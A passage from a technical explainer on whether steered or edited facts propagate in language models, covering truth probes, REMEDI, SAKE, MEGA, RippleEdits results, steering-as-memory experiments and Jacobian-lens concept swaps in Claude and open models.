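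When Schouten and colleagues changed the text of the premise, the probes responded to relevant premises but often to irrelevant ones too. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason. In text, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model can predict later words better by tracking whether the text so far is true. The paper shows that a one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorises individual facts and then, over a longer period, learns to separate true from false along a line. It also reports supporting evidence from pretrained language models.

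If truth directions arise this way, steering p towards truth might partly work by making the model treat the whole document as reliable. The model would then be more likely to rate any statement that follows as true, including "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" and "Tokyo Tower is in Madrid". The result would count as propagation only if the rating for the Italy statement rose clearly more than the rating for the Madrid statement.

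A proper test would resemble the one by Shih and colleagues, who changed a state at one token and checked how a later move affected it. Researchers would steer a statement p at its own tokens, leave its entailment q unsteered, and record the model's answers about q, not-p and an unrelated statement. Nobody appears to have published how often steering a statement's truth value also changes the model's answers about what the statement entails.

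### How coherent models are without steering

Any such rate would need a baseline, because models don't always accept what follows from their ordinary beliefs. The Leap-of-Thought dataset can provide one. Each example has a statement A ("Birds have wings"), a link ("A blackbird is a bird") and a conclusion B ("Blackbirds have wings"). Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, asked models about each part separately. Coherence is how often a model accepts B when it accepts both A and the link. Contrapositive coherence is how often it denies A when it accepts the link and denies B.

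| Model | Accuracy | Coherence | Contrapositive coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 91.1% | 88.6% | 85.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.7% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4 | 89.9% | 84.7% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.6% | 84.0% | 87.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.8% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| Claude 2.0 | 71.0% | 72.6% | 84.2% |

Across the 14 models, coherence ranged from 72.6% to 88.6%, and contrapositive coherence from 78.9% to 89.6%. The small models that Hase and colleagues tested in 2021, also on Leap-of-Thought data, scored only 16.5% on the contrapositive. Some of the improvement may come from cleaner questions, since Ward and colleagues removed 593 of the 1,289 examples for errors such as labelling "A flower is a plant" as never true.

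These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, a more recent paper, uses a much stricter measure. It took probabilities from probes and checked four inequalities that should hold between two statements and a conditional linking them. One is that "if x, then P" can't be more probable than P itself. In every model and subject area, at most 0.206% of pairs satisfied all four. But the check allowed an error of only 10⁻⁸, so discrepancies far too small to affect an answer counted as failures. The result is better evidence about probe probabilities than about how often a model would contradict itself.

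The Leap-of-Thought figures are therefore the more useful baseline, although they probably overstate the models' ability to infer. A model that has separately memorised "Birds have wings" and "Blackbirds have wings" will be coherent without inferring anything, and across the 14 models coherence had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. By contrast, a model has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in France, so if it is steered to accept that the tower is in Rome and then also accepts that it is in Italy, it can't be relying on a stored fact about the tower's country. A steered model that accepted such consequences in 85% of cases, while passing the negation and unrelated-statement controls, would be doing something harder than GPT-4 did to score about the same.

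## Steering one particular fact

Unlike a truth direction, which isn't specific to any one fact, some methods steer a single fact. For example, they are meant to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome even when the prompt doesn't mention Rome. Researchers have tested two of these methods, along with weight edits, on RippleEdits. The scores are among the closest published evidence on how far a steered fact propagates, but they are easy to misread because the steering often contains more than the fact itself.

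### Adding an attribute to an entity

REMEDI adds W·h_attr + b, a learned transformation of an attribute vector h_attr, to the model's representation of an entity. For example, researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and average its activations over "is in Rome" to get h_attr. They then add the transformed vector at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" in a new prompt that doesn't mention Rome, and attention can carry the change to later tokens.

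Hernandez and colleagues trained W and b on 5,000 examples from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of invented changes to facts, such as the footballer Megan Rapinoe playing tennis. Training made the new answer more probable and the old one less so. The same W and b work for facts outside the training set.

For CounterFact, the method worked best in early layers of GPT-J, and Hernandez and colleagues chose layer 1. This suggests that the edit has to happen before the model retrieves stored information about the entity. Editing this early also leaves nearly the whole network to compute the consequences.

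On 5,000 other examples, the new answer became more probable than the old one 98.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% when the new fact was put in the prompt. This test is easy to pass, since the new answer doesn't have to be the most probable word overall.

The model's descriptions of the entity also changed a good deal. When Hernandez and colleagues steered GPT-J to treat opera as the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field, it wrote that he was a composer born in Venice who had studied in Rome. That is a plausible life for an opera composer, but working in opera doesn't entail being born in Italy. Whether the new birthplace counts as a consequence of the new fact or as damage depends on the scenario we imagine.

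### Whether related properties follow

Hernandez and colleagues tested such associations more systematically with a dataset of typical features that people had listed for 541 everyday concepts. They used REMEDI to give a concept a feature it lacked, such as "is used for chopping wood", and measured how the probabilities of other features changed. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

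| Feature | New feature stated in the prompt | New feature added with REMEDI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Often accompanies the new feature | +0.4 | +7.1 |
| Belonged to the concept already | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random | 0.0 | +0.2 |

The random features are a good control because a vector that made every description more probable would have raised their probabilities too. The correlation between the model's probabilities for the accompanying features and how often people listed the two features together also rose, from 0.11 to 0.29.

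However, Hernandez and colleagues trained REMEDI on this very task. For this experiment, they fitted W and b to 5,000 pairs of features that often occur together, rewarding predictions of the second feature when they added the first. They tested it on different pairs, but they split the pairs at random, so the same feature could appear in both the training and test sets. W may therefore have learned to add a feature together with those that usually accompany it. In that case, the inference would take place in W, and the language model would only output the result.

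Another of their experiments has the same problem. They took a sentence from a person's biography, such as one about specialising in pediatric trauma, and used REMEDI to add it to the person's first name. GPT-J then picked the right occupation out of 28 in 66% of cases, compared with 5% when given only the name. The task resembles a consequence question because the chosen sentences often imply an occupation without naming it, but the training examples rewarded exactly this step from biography to occupation.

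The CounterFact version of REMEDI is a cleaner case because its training targets were the new facts. Hernandez and colleagues compared the text that GPT-J wrote about each edited entity with Wikipedia text about other entities that really have the new attribute. REMEDI's similarity score was 33.6, compared with 21.6 when the prompt stated the fact. Replacing the entity's name with the name of something that really has the attribute gave 33.0, so REMEDI did as well as a real example. But this measure counts shared vocabulary, so a model that started using words like "Italian" and "piazza" would score well even if it still represented the tower as being in France.

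### Mapping old answers to new ones

REMEDI adds one vector at the start of the network. A later method, Steering Activations for Knowledge Editing (SAKE), acts at the very end. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, represent a fact by a whole set of prompts whose answers should change. For the Eiffel Tower, the procedure would be:

1. Write about 100 paraphrases of the direct question, such as "The city where the Eiffel Tower stands is". Add prompts about consequences, such as "The country where the Eiffel Tower stands is".
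2. Run each prompt and record the final-layer activation at its last token, where the model is about to give the old answer.
3. Run each prompt again after an instruction that makes the model give the new answer, such as an instruction to repeat a sentence containing it. Record the activation again.
4. Fit a map from the first set of activations to the second.
5. When a relevant question arrives, apply the map to its last activation and let the model continue.

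The map has the form m(h) = Ah + b. Write μ_s and Σ_s for the average and covariance of the old activations, and μ_t and Σ_t for those of the new ones. Then

A = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

b = μ_t − Aμ_s

This solves the optimal transport problem of turning one distribution into another while moving everything as little as possible. It is exact for normal distributions. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the old activations have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new ones have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, an activation of 3 becomes 8. Ordinary steering would add only the difference between the averages, giving 6.

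So SAKE can shift the activations for different questions by different amounts, which ordinary steering can't. It might turn an activation that would produce "Paris" into one that produces "Rome", and one that would produce "France" into one that produces "Italy".

But the only step after the map is the one that converts activations into word probabilities, so no later layer could start from Rome and look up its country. If the model's next word is "Italy", the map must have supplied it.

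The late position may also explain why models steered with SAKE so often keep the new answer when challenged. The map changes the final activation after every layer has processed the objection, so it can override any effect the objection had. Scialanga and colleagues tested this with prompts such as one saying that the old answer was correct and apologising for the confusion. The steered models still gave the new answer in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 1% to 33% after ROME edits. Scialanga and colleagues count this as robustness, but someone who merely believed that the tower was in Rome would become less sure when told otherwise.

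### The gate that decides when to steer

If the map were always active, it would distort answers about everything else. SAKE therefore has a gate, which compares an embedding of each new prompt with the centre of the embeddings for the fact's prompts. If the distance is below a threshold ε, the map applies. Otherwise the model runs normally. A larger ε applies the map to more paraphrases but also to more unrelated questions.

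The restaurant question about Le Jules Verne doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower, so the gate may stay closed. The model would then answer "Paris" because it wasn't steered. If the model still places Tokyo Tower in Tokyo, that may also be because the gate stayed closed. To check whether the gate explains these results, researchers could report how often it opened on each kind of question and repeat the test with it forced open.

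### Steering the attention pathway

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, chose where to steer by studying what changes inside a model when an edit works. In models edited by four methods, including ROME and fine-tuning, they measured how much each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs raised or lowered the log-probability of the new and old answers. Attention in the middle and late layers promoted the new answer most, and both attention and feed-forward layers suppressed the old one.

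Their method, MEGA, fits the same kind of map as SAKE but applies it across many layers, to the residual stream just after attention has added its output. It first compresses the activations to the 512 directions in which they vary most. For RippleEdits, MEGA steers the last 17 of GPT2-XL's 48 layers (31 to 47) and the last 19 of LLaMA2-7B's 32 (13 to 31). It uses SAKE's gate.

Since MEGA starts at an earlier layer than SAKE, later layers could in principle derive the country from the steered city. However, Cao and colleagues also used consequence prompts to fit the map, with ten for each fact plus slightly altered copies of their activations. A correct answer could therefore come from the map or from the layers after it.

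### Scores on RippleEdits

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on 120 edits to facts about well-known subjects. MEMIT, a method related to ROME, spreads each edit over several layers. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Direct question | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 96 | 22 | 0 | 53 | 27 |
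| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 55 | 24 | 0 | 22 | 38 |
| GPT2-XL, SAKE | 45 | 60 | 35 | 70 | 38 |
| GPT2-XL, MEGA | 80 | 28 | 45 | 64 | 32 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ROME | 99 | 20 | 4 | 73 | 53 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MEMIT | 98 | 18 | 3 | 79 | 41 |
| LLaMA2-7B, SAKE | 47 | 13 | 24 | 63 | 48 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MEGA | 82 | 7 | 25 | 64 | 33 |

Both steering methods do much better than weight edits on compositionality II, where the changed fact is the second hop. This is weak evidence of propagation, because a map that only makes the new object more likely would also answer these questions correctly.

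Compositionality I is the better test. On LLaMA2-7B, MEGA gets only 7% of these questions right, although it changes 82% of the direct answers. ROME does better on both measures. MEGA also preserves only 33% of the answers about the same subject that shouldn't change. Both of MEGA's low scores would make sense if it often answered other questions about the subject with the new object, but Cao and colleagues don't report which wrong answers it gave.

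The consequence scores cover all changes, including any that failed on the direct question, so none of these figures is a propagation rate. Dividing the compositionality I score by the direct score gives a crude estimate of that rate, about 9% for MEGA and 20% for ROME on LLaMA2-7B. This assumes that every success on a compositionality I question came from a change that worked on the direct question, and that such changes were as common among the 73 cases with compositionality I questions as among all cases.

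The models are also old, with GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) dating from 2019 and LLaMA2-7B from 2023. Small models often fail multi-hop questions about true facts, and the comparison doesn't include the unedited models' scores on similar questions about real facts. Cao and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings about attention hold in larger or newer models.

### High consequence scores without the belief

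On GPT2-XL, SAKE changed only 45% of the direct answers but scored 60% on compositionality I and 70% on aliasing. This is strange because, if success on those two tests depended on the new belief, it should usually be less common than a changed direct answer.

Part of the explanation is that some answers count as correct even though no edit produced them. Cao and colleagues also tried steering only GPT2-XL's feed-forward outputs, which changed at most 7% of the direct answers. These versions still scored between 24% and 42% on compositionality I. Some questions probably have the same answer before and after the change, which is why screening matters. MEGA's 28% on GPT2-XL therefore isn't clearly better than the scores from steering that hardly changes the direct answers.

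The aliasing scores are even less stable. Six of the eight feed-forward versions scored 94% to 100% and the other two scored zero, which suggests that very few questions contributed to each score.

The other part of the explanation is that Scialanga and colleagues used the consequence prompts to help fit the map, with ten for each fact on GPT2-XL and about 50 on LLaMA2-7B. They don't describe holding out any relations for the test, so some of the correct answers may come directly from the fitting.

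Their own comparison, on all 885 changes to well-known facts, helps show how much this might matter. It includes their version of ActAdd, which adds the difference between one activation taken just before the model produces the old object and one taken just before it produces the new one. It also includes a simpler SAKE that adds the same average shift to every question. All figures are again percentages.

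| Model and method | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Subject aliasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 38.6 | 16.7 | 52.0 |
| GPT2-XL, ActAdd | 26.6 | 29.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT2-XL, SAKE with a constant shift | 47.9 | 32.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT2-XL, SAKE | 50.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ROME | 27.5 | 8.3 | 47.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ActAdd | 9.6 | 18.1 | 47.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B, SAKE with a constant shift | 20.8 | 20.6 | 50.2 |
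| LLaMA2-7B, SAKE | 44.3 | 27.6 | 53.3 |

ActAdd's vector is computed from the two objects alone, yet ActAdd scores higher than ROME on compositionality II in both models. This supports the idea that pushing the model towards the new object helps on such questions. On compositionality I, where that push shouldn't help, ActAdd scores well below ROME.

SAKE's biggest advantage is on compositionality I in LLaMA2-7B, where replacing the constant shift with the full map raised the score from 20.8% to 44.3%. Aliasing rose by only three points. The full map can treat the country question differently from the city question, and it had about 50 consequence prompts to learn this from. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, SAKE scored only 13% on the same model. The two studies used different subsets of questions, but if Cao and colleagues gave SAKE ten consequence prompts, as they did MEGA, the smaller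 number could explain much of the gap.

Scialanga and colleagues tested whether the extra prompts would also help a weight edit. They used MEMIT to make the main change and ten of the consequence prompts as simultaneous edits. It scored 20.7% on compositionality I in GPT2-XL and 17.2% in LLaMA2-7B, below ROME in both. So the extra prompts don't guarantee a high score. But this doesn't show that SAKE infers anything, because several edits to one subject can interfere with each other in ways that a fitted map avoids. A better test would fit SAKE on paraphrases alone.

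### Storing a fact as one average shift

Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, avoided this problem by using no training and no consequence prompts. He tested whether a model could remember a user's statement if the change it caused in the model's activations was stored. He used 12 facts about an imaginary user, such as "My dog's name is Pepper", in Qwen3.5 models with two and nine billion parameters. The models had no earlier belief about the dog, so the new fact didn't have to displace an old one.

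To store a fact, Jumle ran three ordinary follow-up messages, once with the fact before them and once without it. For each message, he averaged the difference in activations over the message's tokens. In a later conversation that didn't contain the fact, a gate opened if the topic resembled the stored one, and the average difference was added to the activations at three late layers.

He then asked a direct question, such as "What's my dog's name?", and made two requests that depended on the fact without asking for it. When the fact was a sister's name, one request was to write her a short birthday message. A language model judged whether each reply was coherent and used the right name as a fact about the user.

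At best, the smaller model used the fact properly in 15% of its replies to these requests, and the larger model in 12%. When the prompt stated the fact, the figures were 96% and 98%. A stronger shift made the models say the word more often but didn't help them use the fact. At twice the best strength, 89% of the smaller model's replies and 86% of the larger model's mentioned the fact without using it properly, and most of them got stuck in a loop. For example, when asked for the dog's name, the larger model repeated "Pepper" over and over.

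The scoring method also matters, because a test that only searched for "Pepper" would have counted the loops as successes. One judging model that Jumle tried did worse, since 48% of the replies it credited with using a fact didn't contain the relevant name. Jumle excluded that model, and two judges from other model families agreed that proper use was rare.

Jumle also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is my dog called Pepper?" and "Is my dog called Max?". Without the fact, the models answered no to every question and so got half right. With the fact in the prompt, they reached 94%. Steering never raised accuracy above half. In the larger model, a strong shift made "yes" more likely by almost the same amount whether it was correct or wrong. Yuan and Vlachos found the same kind of label bias.

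Jumle attributes the failures to the stored shift being the same average for every question, which removes most of what depends on the question. When the fact is in the prompt instead, attention can retrieve the information relevant to each question. When he converted the stored shifts into word probabilities at each layer, the right name reached the top ten only in about the last sixth of the network. Halfway through, its median rank was about 70,000 out of 248,000 tokens.

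A separate experiment tested which part of the prompt models read a fact from. Jumle gave two small Qwen models the sentence "My dog's name is Rocky", then the question, and inserted activations from the same prompt with "Pepper" in place of "Rocky". Inserting them at the name switched the answer completely, but inserting them at the word "dog" in the question had no effect. This supports the claim that the models read the name from where it appears in the prompt, though it doesn't prove that averaging caused the steering to fail.

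The steering mostly failed to install the fact. At low strength, the models usually answered the direct question by saying that they didn't know, and at high strength they produced loops. There was therefore little to propagate, and the 15% is not a propagation rate. The result also doesn't rule out REMEDI, which trains its vector and adds it at the entity's token in an early layer. Jumle's preliminary search on the smaller model covered layers 4 to 23, but it used the untrained average and found effects specific to the fact only in the last five layers.

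Jumle also stored dislikes such as "I can't stand jazz music" in the same way, but varied what he subtracted. When he subtracted the average for similar dislikes, such as rock and pop, the vector kept the topic but lost the attitude, and the larger model recommended Miles Davis. When he subtracted the opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan", the vector pushed recommendations away from jazz. He tested only seven or eight dislikes, but the direction of the effect was the same in both models. A vector for "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" could likewise make a model more likely to output "Paris", unless researchers subtract activations for the claim that it is there.

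### Vectors that control how a model uses a note

Zhao and Wu (2026), in *TASK Memory*, cite Jumle's result and give steering a different job. In their system, a text note in the prompt states each new fact. A removable weight edit can add it to the model as well. Two steering vectors then control whether the model relies on the note:

- The adopt vector makes the model follow the note when a question is about its subject.
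- The restrain vector makes the model answer as if the note weren't there when a question is about something else.

A gate chooses between them by checking whether the model's activations for the question match those for the note's subject.

In Qwen3-8B, steering without the note gave the new answer to 1.7% of paraphrased CounterFact questions, almost the same as the 1.8% for the unmodified model. Zhao and Wu always trained the adopt vector with the note present, so training didn't require the vector to encode the answer. The result therefore doesn't rule out storing a fact through steering. With the note, the two vectors raised correct answers from 88.2% to 96.7%. They also reduced how often the model wrongly gave the note's answer to questions about other subjects, from 39.2% to 7.5%.

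Vectors trained for a different fact still produced about 60% of the overall improvement, which also confirms that the vectors mostly hold a general instruction.

Zhao and Wu also tested 600 multi-hop questions from MQuAKE on Qwen3-8B.

| What the model received | New answer | Old answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.8% | 27.5% |
| Weight edit | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Text note | 69.0% | 6.5% |
| Text note and both steering vectors | 62.2% | 9.2% |
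| Text note and adopt vector only | 69.3% | 6.3% |
| Text note and weight edit | 76.8% | 3.2% |
| Text note, weight edit and adopt vector | 76.5% | 3.0% |

Adding both vectors to the note lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 62.2%. Zhao and Wu attribute this to the restrain vector. A multi-hop question doesn't name its bridge entity, so the gate can misclassify a note about that entity as irrelevant and apply the restrain vector, which makes the model ignore the note. Using only the adopt vector avoided the loss but barely improved accuracy. The drop therefore reflects the gate's failure to recognise indirect questions rather than a failure of the steered belief to propagate.

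The weight edit is more informative about propagation because it does contain the fact. With the edit alone, the model gave the new answer to 95.3% of CounterFact's original questions and 79.7% of the paraphrases, but to only 5.5% of the MQuAKE questions. The edit also halved the share of MQuAKE questions that got the old answer, so it disrupted the old chain of facts far more often than it led the model to the new answer.

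A newer editing method doesn't necessarily do better, even on direct questions. Zhao and Wu compared ROME and MEMIT with the newer method AlphaEdit, which restricts each edit to reduce its effect on other knowledge. They tested 300 facts from a question-answering dataset and calculated a score from accuracy on original and paraphrased questions and preservation of other answers. ROME scored 0.756, MEMIT 0.739 and AlphaEdit 0.720, while their own edit scored 0.866. The score includes no consequence questions, and the same kind of edit that scored highest here got 5.5% on MQuAKE.

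## Swapping the concept a model is reasoning with

REMEDI, SAKE and MEGA are methods for giving a model a new fact about one subject. A concept swap instead relies on information the model already has about the replacement concept. Most of the evidence on concept swaps comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Claude models by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic.

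### The Jacobian lens

To swap a concept, researchers first need a direction that stands for it. Suppose we nudge the residual stream by a small vector δ at layer ℓ and position t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final-layer residual stream at that position and at every later position t′. For a small nudge, the change is roughly linear:

δh_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

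The matrix of derivatives in brackets is called a Jacobian. On a single prompt, it mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever the model happens to be doing in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

They then multiply J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns a final-layer vector into a score for each token. The product has one row per token, called a Jacobian lens vector. The row for "spider" is the direction at layer ℓ that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. Ranking all the tokens by their scores for a given activation shows which words that activation inclines the model to say.

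If we replace J_ℓ in the Jacobian lens with the identity matrix, we get the logit lens, an older method that reads every layer as though it were the last. The two methods agree near the end of the network, but the Jacobian lens finds meaningful words at earlier layers than the logit lens does. In all three Claude models tested, swaps along Jacobian-lens vectors changed answers more often than swaps along logit-lens vectors.

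Even the Jacobian lens produces mostly noise in about the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it mainly predicts the next word. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers in between the workspace, after global workspace theory, which explains consciousness as the brain making selected information available to many processes at once.

Gurnee and colleagues credit an earlier team, led by a different Li from the one behind Othello-GPT, with decoding the bridge entity of a multi-hop question through the logit lens and changing the answer by patching along the decoded directions. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) also cites Anthropic's earlier *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced hidden multi-step reasoning and rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The newer method takes less work than training a large dictionary of features and labelling each one, because its directions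 come already labelled with the model's own vocabulary.

### What a swap does to the vector

With lens vectors as the columns of V, the swap h ← h + V(σ(c) − c) exchanges the coefficients of the two concepts, c = V⁺h. The pseudoinverse V⁺ is needed because the vectors for related concepts overlap. In an invented residual stream with only three entries, let

- v_spider = (1, 0, 0)
- v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
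- h = (5.6, 0.8, 2)

The vector h is five units of "spider" plus one of "ant", with an unrelated component in the third entry. The pseudoinverse recovers the coefficients 5 and 1, whereas the dot products of h with the two vectors are 5.6 and 4, which makes "ant" look almost as active as "spider". Swapping the 5 and the 1 gives one unit of "spider" and five of "ant", so h becomes (4, 4, 2), with the third entry unchanged.

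Researchers can also make the swap stronger. If we double the whole change, the coefficients become −3 for "spider" and 9 for "ant", so the activation contains a negative amount of "spider" and more "ant" than it originally contained "spider". A result that appears only at double strength is therefore weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the concept.

### From spiders to ants

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When they swapped it for "ant" at every token position, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They supplied only the animal, so the model had to produce the number of legs itself.

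Another example makes it harder to argue that the swap only promotes a word. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answers 大 ("big"), and the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" along the way. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changes the answer to 长 ("long").

For a more systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues used 50 two-hop prompts and replaced the real intermediate concept in each with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful if the answer that fit the replacement became the model's most probable next token. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 40% to 67% for Haiku and 56% to 81% for the two larger models, so the gap between them could be due to chance.

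These results show that later layers can often carry out the second hop on a concept that researchers inserted, which a steered belief also needs in order to propagate. They are not propagation rates, because the prompts have no target proposition and no direct question whose answer has to flip first.

### Checking for an answer hidden in the vector

Gurnee and colleagues tried swapping the animals and directly swapping the answer 8 for 6 over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the animals, the intermediate concept, took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" vector contains a little of "6" and supplies the answer itself, since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth. They measured the difference only on trials where the swap succeeded, so the result doesn't explain the failures.

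Arithmetic provides a stronger control, because the same replacement should give different answers depending on where it goes. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model computes 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues made these swaps in Sonnet 4.5:

| Swap | Answer it implies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became much more likely |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became much more likely |
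| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | The answer changed to 70 |
| 4 or 17 for another number | A different first sum | Almost no effect |

The vector for 63 promoted different answers in the first two rows, so it wasn't simply carrying an answer. The model applied whatever steps remained. A separate test on Opus 4.5, which replaced each value at a single layer, also showed the order of the steps. On a depth scale from 0 to 100, replacing 21 worked around layer 71, replacing 42 around layer 79, and replacing the final value only in the last few layers.

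The last row of the table shows that a swap can fail even when the model uses the concept being swapped. The model uses 4 and 17 to find the first sum, but it seems to do this with representations that the lens vectors don't capture.

### A small component carries most of the effect

Lens vectors might work only because they are built from their effects on output words. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues represented each intermediate concept in a second way. To represent "China", for example, they averaged the activations on prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts.

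They split each of these probe vectors into two parts. The first was the best approximation they could build from 25 lens vectors with non-negative weights, and it accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. The second was the remainder. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that can be built from a few lens vectors in this way. They then repeated the swap on 90 two-hop prompts.

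| Vectors swapped | Answer followed the swap |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

Swapping the remainder still changed more than a quarter of the answers. But this effect almost disappeared when Gurnee and colleagues held the J-space coordinates at the values they had without any swap. The remainder therefore seems to work mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which the model then reasons from.

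The contrast was sharper when the model only had to name a concept. The researchers asked it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, then swapped its choice for another before it replied. Swapping with ordinary lens vectors put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 88% of trials. For vectors made by asking the model to "Tell me about" each concept, swapping only the J-space part did so in 59% of trials, and swapping only the remainder did so in 5%. All the swaps were the same size.

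Both results matter for steering vectors made from average activations. Most of such a vector may describe the concept accurately but have little influence on the model's answers, much as truth probes can pick up features that the model barely uses. A weak effect on consequence questions could therefore come from how the vector was made rather than from the model's failure to reason.

### One swap for many questions

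The spider prompt tests one use of one concept. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a single swap on several questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", Sonnet 4.5 completed prompts about France's capital, language and continent with the answers for China. A vector that only promoted "Beijing" couldn't have produced the language and continent answers.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts and four kinds of question, which made 192 trials. The swap succeeded in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength.

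Success rates varied greatly between categories. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with number words. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, mostly months. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, though the answer that fitted the replacement concept often appeared lower in its ranking.

Success depended on how strongly the concept was already present, which Gurnee and colleagues measured as the cosine similarity between the unmodified residual stream and the concept's lens vector. This dependence is consistent with the swap formula, because exchanging two coefficients that are both close to zero changes very little. Countries had the highest similarity and number words the lowest. It is unclear why number words scored so low. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or represent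 them in a form that the vectors for number words don't match. The arithmetic swaps worked, so the problem can't apply to every number in every task.

A similar problem affects names that take more than one token. The lens has no vector for "Tchaikovsky", only for the fragment "tch", and swapping fragments doesn't work. Gurnee and colleagues instead collected passages that each lead up to a given word, averaged the activations just before the word would appear, and adjusted for how activations normally vary. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", and swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with the new vectors changed this to "German". In a test of 112 swaps, lens vectors did much worse on multi-token names than on single-token ones, while the new vectors worked about equally well on both. Researchers who want to swap one landmark for another,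 such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, would probably need the new kind of vector.

### Tasks that ignore the swap

Even a swap that works well on some questions can leave other behaviour unchanged. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language and author that Claude named, but not the language it wrote in or its ability to spot a change of language. The same swap made it give "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the currency before the euro. Across the eight passages, the answers to questions like these changed on essentially every trial, so an ineffective vector can't explain the unchanged tasks.

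A second experiment used the length of a line of text. Claude can end its lines at roughly the right width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 11 passages and swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties. In one of them:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the line length | 46 | 65 |
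| Give the first letter of the line length | F | S |
| Continue the text | Normal line break | Same line break |

Here the lens showed almost no numbers when the model was only continuing the text. They appeared when the question required them, and most often when the model had to turn the number into a letter. But with the Spanish passages, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every task. So a task may not use a concept even when that concept is visible in the workspace.

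The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues used sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different country. On 63 items, removing the implied concept's vector from the early workspace layers barely affected the first task but made the model about five times as likely to give the forbidden answer in the second. Removing it from the late layers made the model less likely to name the concept in either task.

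For the Eiffel Tower, this means a swap in the late layers might change the city the model names without changing what the model rules out. Researchers who check only the direct question when choosing layers could easily miss this.

### Reproductions on open models

Anthropic has released code for the lens, and the interpretability site Neuronpedia has published ready-made lenses for dozens of open models. *J-Space* used one of these on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model. At the end of the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 and body parts such as "legs" and "claws" at later layers. This reproduces the reading of the hidden concept but not the swap.

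*JLence*, an informal reproduction published as a code repository, rebuilt the method from a written description and tested swaps on Qwen and Gemma models with up to nine billion parameters. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency together, most strongly in the largest model. *JLence* also applied the swap to a question about Germany's capital, where the answer should have stayed Berlin.

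| Model | Continent of France after the swap | Capital of Germany after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Asia (0.70) | Probability of Berlin fell from 0.48 to 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Asia (0.90) | Probability of Beijing stayed near 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Asia (0.96) | Beijing (0.72) |

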